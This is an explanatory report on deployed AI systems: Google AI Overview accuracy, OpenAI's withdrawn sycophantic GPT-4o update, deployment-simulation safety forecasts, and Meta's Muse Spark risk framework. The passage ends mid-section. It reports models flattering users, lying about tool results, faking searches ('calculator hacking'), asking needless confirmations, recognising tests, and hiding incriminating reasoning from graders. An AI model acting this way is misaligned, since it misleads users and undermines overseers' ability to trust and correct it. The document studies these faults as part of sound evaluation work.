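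In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 queries that were trending on Google, from the US, over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had an AI model compare each claim with the full text of the linked pages.

The linked pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these claims were not mentioned in any source, but 2.7% of all claims were contradicted by a source. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its sources described a flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit. The researchers did not read linked social media posts and videos. If these supported every claim they might have covered, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

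Oumi's equivalent figure was 33%. Oumi asked harder questions and compared claims only with the linked passages, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither figure measures how often answers were false, because an unsupported claim can be true and a source can be wrong. For example, an overview that accurately repeated the satire about rocks would have passed both tests.

### Health answers

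In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that an AI overview had wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". Other overviews gave misleading information about liver function tests and listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The newspaper collected examples of bad answers rather than a random sample, so its investigation gives no error rate.

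Google replied that the vast majority of its overviews were factual, that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets (Slashdot, *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, 2026). It then removed some of the health summaries (Gregory, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, 2026). The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, had noticed that repeating the same search produced a different summary each time, so a single test search can miss a bad answer.

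Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, provide the error rates that the newspaper investigation could not. In September 2026 they asked Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test. Physicians write a separate marking scheme for each HealthBench question, which gives points for what a good answer should include and deducts them for specific mistakes. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. In an earlier check on a sample of physician-graded answers, it had agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another.

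The result depends heavily on which part of the marking scheme one uses:

| Measure | Overviews marked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
| Recommended care with suitable urgency in an emergency | 413 | 94.9% |
| Made an inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had listed in advance | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Points earned out of all those available | 3,474 | 38.2% |

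Of the overviews that passed the general check, 28% made a claim that physicians had listed as one to avoid. In one question, the listed error was to recommend checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. The overviews sent people for help urgently enough in 94.9% of emergency cases, but failed to do so in the remaining cases, about 20 in all.

The overall score was low mostly because the Overviews left things out. Overviews are short, and the physicians had written their marking schemes for somewhat longer answers. The questions were also longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words, although the main findings held when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at shorter, single questions. They report no reply from Google.

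The two academic studies disagree about how often sources support the claims in AI answers. Xu and colleagues found that sources supported 95% of claims in health overviews, the highest rate among their 19 categories, but they had only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the linked pages supported about 57% of the claims that had links. They used a different checking model, which they found to be stricter than human readers, and corrected their estimate for this. The differences in questions and methods probably explain part of the gap, but neither study can establish how much.

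### From error rates to wrong answers per day

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. The number of wrong AI overviews per day is the number of daily searches multiplied by the share that show an overview and by the share of those overviews that are wrong. Neither share is known for ordinary searches, so press estimates vary widely.

Sims puts the number of inaccurate answers at 57 million an hour, which requires an overview on every search and a 10% error rate. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, puts it at up to 225 billion a year, or about 620 million a day, which fits a 9% error rate if half of all searches show an overview. The trending queries that Xu and colleagues studied suggest that closer to 14% of searches show one, but half of those queries were about sport, so they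 aren't typical.

| Searches with an overview | Wrong answers a day if 9% are wrong | Wrong answers a day if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 billion | 140 million |
| 50% | 620 million | 70 million |
| 14% | 170 million | 19 million |

The 1% column is a guess at the error rate if ordinary questions are much easier than SimpleQA. Even the lowest figure in the table is 19 million wrong answers a day. By comparison, if Google's 2024 violation rate still held and people typed every query equally often, a 14% share would produce fewer than 300 policy violations a day. Both figures could be correct, because nearly all wrong answers are of a kind that Google's policies allow.

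Daily estimates from the other studies need further assumptions. If 14% of searches show an overview and each overview makes about 13 claims, Xu and colleagues' rate of 5.3% to 11.0% gives between 1.3 and 2.7 billion unsupported claims a day, though many of these may be true. Agnoli and colleagues found claims that physicians had listed as inaccurate or harmful in about 13% of all the overviews they marked. If 1% of searches are health questions and 27% of these show an overview, as in Xu and colleagues' sample, nearly 5 million people a day would receive such a claim. The true number could be much lower because real health searches are often simpler than the test questions.

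These totals count answers that Google displays, and some people will ignore a false answer or know it is wrong. Google can still be held liable for the errors. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a ruling against the company in June.

### The model most people get

Google's conversational AI Mode lets some users choose a model, but most receive the default. Search Engine Journal reports that Gemini 3 Pro became an option in November 2025 and has remained one, that Gemini 3 Flash became the default in December, and that Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it in May 2026. It also reports that Google later added two newer Flash models and Gemini 4 Argon as options for subscribers only.

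Cost and speed are two reasons to use Flash models in Search. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called response time the critical constraint on running AI in Search, according to Search Engine Journal. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) explains that smaller models also take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different improvements at once. When models change this quickly, an outside audit may describe one that Google has already replaced.

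Google doesn't name a default model for AI Mode in its documentation, and it has announced some changes to the menu through an executive's personal social media account. Specialists who tested AI Mode in August 2026 reported that most users were getting Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, an even smaller model, according to PPC Land's *AI Mode*.

Google's published safety tests depend mainly on how capable a model is. It ran the full set on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, because that model was much improved. When Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash, it said it had strengthened the safeguards against help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'*. Google tests its largest models for the same dangers. None of these tests measures how often a health answer in Search is wrong.

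Tests of a large model can be an unreliable guide to smaller ones. Google's email attacks, for example, had very different results on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google could still argue that such tests provide some evidence about smaller models, because some of these are based on larger ones. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, Google's model card describes Gemini 3.5 Flash as based on Gemini 3 Flash, which is based on Gemini 3 Pro.

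The way models were rolled out also depended on their capability. Google began making Gemini 3 Flash the worldwide default in AI Mode on the day it introduced the model, and Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced the same immediate switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, despite the size of AI Mode's audience. Argon, by contrast, went first to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders and reached paying subscribers 13 days later. Google may have tested the Flash models on a share of search traffic beforehand, as it did with overviews in 2024, but it did not release them to the public in comparable stages.

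This order makes sense for cyberattacks, because a weaker model is less useful to an attacker. For wrong answers, the number of users matters more. If Google shows 1.9 billion overviews a day, as a 14% share implies, a rise of one percentage point in the error rate means 19 million more wrong answers a day. Long delays can also leave users with more wrong answers. The move to Gemini 3 cut the error rate from 15% to 9% in Oumi's test, and users would have had to wait for that improvement if Google had kept the older model in place for further testing.

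### Whether a default needs stricter testing

People choose to open a chatbot, but Xu and colleagues point out that overviews appear on a page people opened to search the web, and that many readers may not realise a machine wrote the answer. If readers neither chose an AI answer nor check it, they rely mostly on the company's own tests for protection. This argument applies less to AI Mode, whose users have chosen the feature, though usually not the model.

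Agnoli and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research which found that people rarely check an AI overview against its sources. Other evidence is fairly consistent with this. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users reported no greater satisfaction, although Google had claimed in 2024 that overviews made people more satisfied. Another study they cite found that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

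Some readers who don't click through have no need to check the answer, such as someone who only wanted a shop's opening hours. Checking may also help less than one would expect. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the linked pages supported an overview and how accurate it was, and overviews without links scored about as well as the rest. Among overviews for the riskiest questions, where an error could do the most harm, 17.6% gave readers no links to check, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

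Warnings are a weak substitute for testing. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google puts a notice under its AI answers that they may include mistakes. Google has also said that overviews tell people when to seek expert advice, but Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google gives these warnings too little prominence on medical answers.

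Choosing to use an AI tool may make little difference, because someone who decides to use a chatbot has not measured its error rate and may trust it just as much. A search page also displays other sources below the overview, which a chatbot may not. Ordinary search results contain errors too, and none of these studies measured how often people would have gotten a wrong answer if Google had shown no overview, so nobody can say whether overviews have made searchers better or worse informed overall.

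The better arguments for a stricter standard concern who sees the overviews and how easily Google can leave them out. Xu and colleagues found an overview on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of others. They suspect that people who search in full questions tend to know less about the subject, which would make them less likely to spot a mistake. A search page without an overview still has its results, whereas a user gets nothing when a chatbot declines to answer. Google can therefore hold overviews to a high standard with little loss to users.

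Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to switch off overviews for questions that are too complex or risky. In September 2026, eight months after Google removed some of its health summaries, 96.4% of the researchers' questions still produced an overview.

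## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update and its later tests on replayed conversations

The studies of AI Overviews mostly measured whether answers were accurate and well supported. A default model can also get worse in ways that such tests would miss. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users got by default, and found that the new version flattered people. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The new version also encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two published explanations. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

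Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval above all else.

### How the update passed its tests

The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company built and tested the update. Each update to the default model combines many small, separately tested changes. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much weight to give each one. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward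 signal, which had limited flattery.

A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can make training favor flattery over honesty. OpenAI's explanations do not give the real weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user-feedback signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. At 50%, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. The flattering answer scores higher once user feedback makes up more than 37.5% of the total.

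The new model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. Its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

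Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The winner was a version called HH inside the company. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

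Before each launch, experienced staff also talk to the new model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The two accounts differ on how clearly the staff warned of a problem. OpenAI says some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from users. It launched the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

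### Why users' approval misled OpenAI

A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. A person with a weak business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, and only find out months later that the advice was bad. They are unlikely to go back and change their rating. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B test could not correct this because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI judged the test by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had just trained the model partly on ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Random assignment could show that the new version caused the rise in approval, but not that it left people better off. Testing HH on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

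Averages also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 150 of them. Even if HH had given all 150 worse answers and they had all switched from approving to disapproving, the overall approval rate would have fallen by only 0.15 percentage points. Some of them might have liked the worse answers, which would have made the drop smaller.

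The rate at which users return has a similar weakness. OpenAI's spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users return because ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, but they may also return because they have become dependent on it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot more often, but it does make frequent use a poor measure of benefit.

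Vocal users complained about HH at once, a very different reaction from the A/B result. One likely reason is that compliments are pleasant in a single answer but become tiresome when they appear in every one. People who complain online are also not a random sample, so their complaints do not prove that most users disliked HH, but they did reveal a fault that had not shown up in OpenAI's random sample.

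### The withdrawal and its limits

OpenAI moved all users to HH in about a day, which left almost no time to collect evidence between stages of the rollout. It then monitored the results for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced the flattery without retraining the model. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

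The Algorithmic Bridge published what it said were the changes to the system prompt, which an outsider had obtained. The changes removed an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI's two explanations do not include this text. If the text is genuine, the system prompt had added to the flattery, and a test of the model without it would have understated the problem.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored GG, the version it had released in March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. The company did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A large audience had exposed HH's sycophancy within two days, but in the month before HH's release, OpenAI had not withdrawn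 GG, whose flattery was milder.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update, HH, was the default for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. Case reports also cannot establish how much ChatGPT contributed to a crisis.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give expert testers more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI still decides when testers' judgement should override favourable metrics.

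OpenAI also still had a commercial reason to prefer an agreeable model. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

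### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use before anyone uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. The new model answers real messages that people sent to an older one, so the test does not depend on whether users approve of the answers. It has five steps:

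1. The researchers pick messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for a grading model, which then counts each kind. If it flags 20 answers in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
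5. After release, they apply the same grading to the model's real answers and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from the deployment of GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the rest concerned dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, so the rates measure only what that model flagged.

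The researchers forecast GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors that had favoured their method in the figures used for comparison. The final results are therefore weaker evidence than a forecast left unchanged since before the release would be.

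### What the forecasts got right and wrong

In their best-known result, Williams and colleagues tested how well deployment simulation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", real messages chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts.

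The Decoder reported the 92% figure without mentioning that it covers only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparable cases, simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Among the cases that met the condition, three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt. Simulation got all three right, but its estimates were based on very few failing answers. For GPT-5.1, the estimate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of about one answer in a sample of 200,000. Without the extremism cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

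The forecasts were typically close to the actual rates, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). At that error, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. Forecast and actual rates were also strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but anyone who knew the previous model's rates could have predicted much of this pattern, because some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others.

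The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely between categories:

| Misbehaviour (flagged answers per 100,000) | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
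| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. It did not. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the later count. If the grader flags K of N answers, a forecast rate p scores

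−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))/N

and a lower score is better. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two times in three.

This scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviours, so a few categories decided the outcome. Simulation's loss on untrue facts roughly cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and its error on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap. Simulation had a smaller error than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer would mainly want a warning of large changes, so the average understates the method's value. But a method that is less accurate when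 little has changed will also raise false alarms.

Simulation gave better estimates than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Because of the late corrections, Williams and colleagues do not count this result as confirmation. The forecasts they registered before the release did not clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

The method's best success and its worst failure both involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as though it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers' audit detected it when they simulated that release in retrospect, so OpenAI could have known about it before launch. This was only a single test of the audit, on a fairly common behaviour, because the researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they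 studied. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. At 100 million answers a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of the expected 1,700.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases on average, and almost certainly at least 10. This conclusion depends on the audit always catching a behaviour that occurs at least 10 times, and one past success is not enough to establish that it does.

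The 20 categories do not include flattery, so it is unclear whether the method would have stopped the GPT-4o update. The two nearest are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs. In both, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was slightly below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was higher, by a factor of 2.5 for emotional reliance. OpenAI could add a category for flattery, but the candidate model writes only one answer to each conversation and the earlier answers come from the old model, so the simulation cannot show how a person changes over weeks of praise. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but that was a preliminary experiment on their existing categories.

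### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment. Because the messages were the same, any gap between the simulated and real rates came from the simulation. To measure the effect of the messages, they compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to messages people had sent to GPT-5.2.

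The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the real product, and say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but cannot control what users ask.

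Messages do change, though, and the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than it did when OpenAI replaced the model. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues drew messages from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts. They also warn that their results come from fairly similar models and do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

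OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reports. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, using conversations with GPT-5.5. It compared one simulation with another to cancel out constant errors. OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Within that total, it forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers) and a fall of roughly 40% in poor responses on mental health (from 0.03% to 0.02%). OpenAI judged that the rise did not materially change the model's risk. Its significance threshold was loose enough that chance alone could flag up to one in ten unchanged categories.

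When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer messages from that model's own deployment, the median error was only a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened. It promised to make such checks possible in future. A developer can be held to its forecast only if the forecast is checked after release, and each improvement to the method can make the previous forecast impossible to check.

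OpenAI did not simulate Terra and Luna, the cheaper models in Sol's family. On OpenAI's challenging prompts about gore, Sol avoided disallowed answers 70.8% of the time, Terra 60.0% and Luna 58.5%. A simulation would have helped show whether that difference matters in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

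In two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning considered how someone might be grading or monitoring it in 62% and 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated conversations, the rates on all three of the researchers' measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The advantage of simulation over OpenAI's existing tests is smaller than these figures suggest, because OpenAI also uses tests based on real messages, such as the challenging prompts, and says that many of these do not have the same problem with test awareness.

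Realistic messages don't remove every sign that a model is being tested. According to a reply to a reader's question in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models also mention being in a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. This happens in real use too, so a model can mention being in a test less often in a simulation without such faults than in the real product.

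A more serious weakness is that the grader needs to read the model's reasoning to detect several of the misbehaviour categories. For example, to determine whether a model stated something it believed to be false, the grader looks for signs of that belief in the reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. If this continues, a simulation could show a falling rate of deception because the grader detects less of it.

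Traditional tests have also become harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra. Transformer reported that Apollo said these rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. This strengthens the case for tests based on real conversations, provided graders can still detect misbehaviour.

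### Tools and long tasks

Simulation is harder when the model takes actions as well as writing replies. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. An untested model with access to the live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' results. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the results realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. They then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of each task and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none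 of the extra information and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A different or stronger judge might detect flaws that GPT-5.4 misses in its own output.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks in the simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI has since used the method to test Astra, using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

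Past tasks help less when a new model can do something earlier ones could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on problems for long periods. During limited use by employees, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

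### Who can run the test

The main study, by Williams and colleagues, excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using OpenAI's programming interface, Codex users, and conversations with file attachments. It also excluded Temporary Chats and people who had refused permission to use their data, who may use ChatGPT for more sensitive matters. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a model behaves when it reads documents in an office or works inside another company's app.

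A product with no users has no conversations to replay. A company adding an assistant to a messaging app for the first time could use conversations from another product, but people may ask different things in a family group chat than on a chatbot's website. It could also release the assistant to a small group first and use their messages to simulate the wider release, as long as the early users resemble the later ones.

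OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so testers still need to use red-teaming or forecast the rates of these rarer failures.

A developer with a popular product has a large advantage in this kind of testing because it has a recent sample of how people use that product, which outsiders lack. A few hundred thousand conversations were enough for most of the forecasts, so a medium-sized service could collect enough. Outsiders can read the forecasts that OpenAI registered for GPT-5.4, but they cannot recount the failures in the private conversations. OpenAI staff ran the studies described here, and OpenAI's models did the grading.

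Public data can partly make up for this. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside testers usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

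In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the error for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks was on average about 37 times the error for other categories. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. Private data would not allow this comparison because the companies cannot share it with one another. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether anything in the answers was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The tests are very different, since Petri uses invented conversations designed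 to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring general quality and common faults more than the rare dangers Petri was built to find.

They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching to another judge, o3, barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

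## Meta's Muse Spark in its assistant and messaging apps

On 8 April 2026, Meta introduced a new model, Muse Spark, in the app and website of its assistant, Meta AI. Meta said the model would follow in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, where people can also use the assistant. Meta's published case for releasing Muse Spark rests mostly on specially designed tests, whereas OpenAI tested its recent models on past conversations. Muse Spark was unusually likely to remark that it was being tested.

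### What Meta published, and when

Before launching Muse Spark, Meta gave early checkpoints to a limited percentage of people using its products, according to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Before this trial, the company ran preliminary safety tests and turned on safeguards to prevent the model from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Meta's account of the release decision includes no results from the trial, but the company promises to report incidents and monitoring results from such trials for future models.

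On launch day, Meta published its safety rules and a summary of its findings. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) claims "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured" and refers readers to the full report, which is dated 28 April, 20 days after launch. This delay did not clearly break Meta's rules, which require a report "in a timely manner" but set no deadline. It is unclear when each of the other four apps switched to Muse Spark, and therefore how many people were using the model before the full report came out.

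Meta was quicker with the next version. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 has the same date as its release, 9 July.

### Meta's three levels of risk

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. For each of these, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes, the events that could lead to them (threat scenarios) and the abilities a model would need to play a part. It then tests for those abilities and assigns one of three levels:

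- **Moderate or lower:** the model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Meta can release it.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta can release it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower.
- **Critical:** continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or releasing it would make one possible that nothing else could, and Meta cannot reduce that risk. Meta can continue development only if it brings the risk down to an acceptable level.

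Meta assigns the risk level before adding safeguards, then judges how much risk remains with them in place. Both judgements depend on what counts as a "substantial" contribution, so two careful people could interpret the same test scores differently.

The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk make these decisions. They consult the legal, policy and compliance teams, and Meta's board has general oversight. The director works under Wang, who also leads the laboratory that builds the models. Wang also promotes the models, and in September he called a later version "very competitive with frontier models", according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). A manager who wants to launch a model may too readily accept that its safeguards are adequate. The framework gives nobody outside Meta the power to stop a release.

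The framework also covers A/B tests. If a trial version is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier versions, Meta must run a preliminary assessment before any users receive it.

### From "high" to "moderate or lower"

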